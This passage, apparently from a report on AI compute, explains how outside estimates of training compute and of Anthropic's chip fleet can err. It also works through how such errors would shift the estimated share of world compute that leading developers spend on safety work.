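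The discussion that followed shows that such an estimate can easily be off by a factor of two. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays Anthropic's clarification that its figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator of training compute, replied by lowering his guess for the Claude Opus 4 models from about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to about 25,000. He had assumed that Anthropic trained them with 8-bit arithmetic, and now thinks it was probably 16-bit. An H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the same chips running for the same time could perform 10^26 operations at 16-bit or 2 × 10^26 at 8-bit.

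Errors like these do not carry over directly to the estimate of the world's chip stock, which rests mainly on what chip companies earned. They also have little effect on the estimated size of Anthropic's fleet. An H100 doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. Anthropic's estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents supply more than 10 billion GPU-hours a year, so one such training run would use less than 1 percent of them. Even if outsiders had overestimated that run fivefold, the estimate of the company's total compute would barely change, but the estimated split of its R&D compute would shift from final training runs toward experiments and other work.

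The estimates of who uses the chips are less certain than the estimate of how many there are. Epoch AI says it relies significantly on the public part of industry analysts' research. Its figure for Anthropic starts from a memo from OpenAI to its own investors that put Anthropic's electrical capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. If its compute were also 42 percent of OpenAI's, it would have had about 730,000 H100-equivalents, below Epoch's 90 percent range. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips.

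Using the lower figure would cut the five developers' share of world compute by about 3 percentage points and the estimated protective share from 4.2 to 4.0 percent. The estimate would fall further if another developer's safety share turned out to be 1 percent instead of 6. If that developer were OpenAI, which has 28 percent of the five developers' compute, the estimate would fall to about 3.8 percent.
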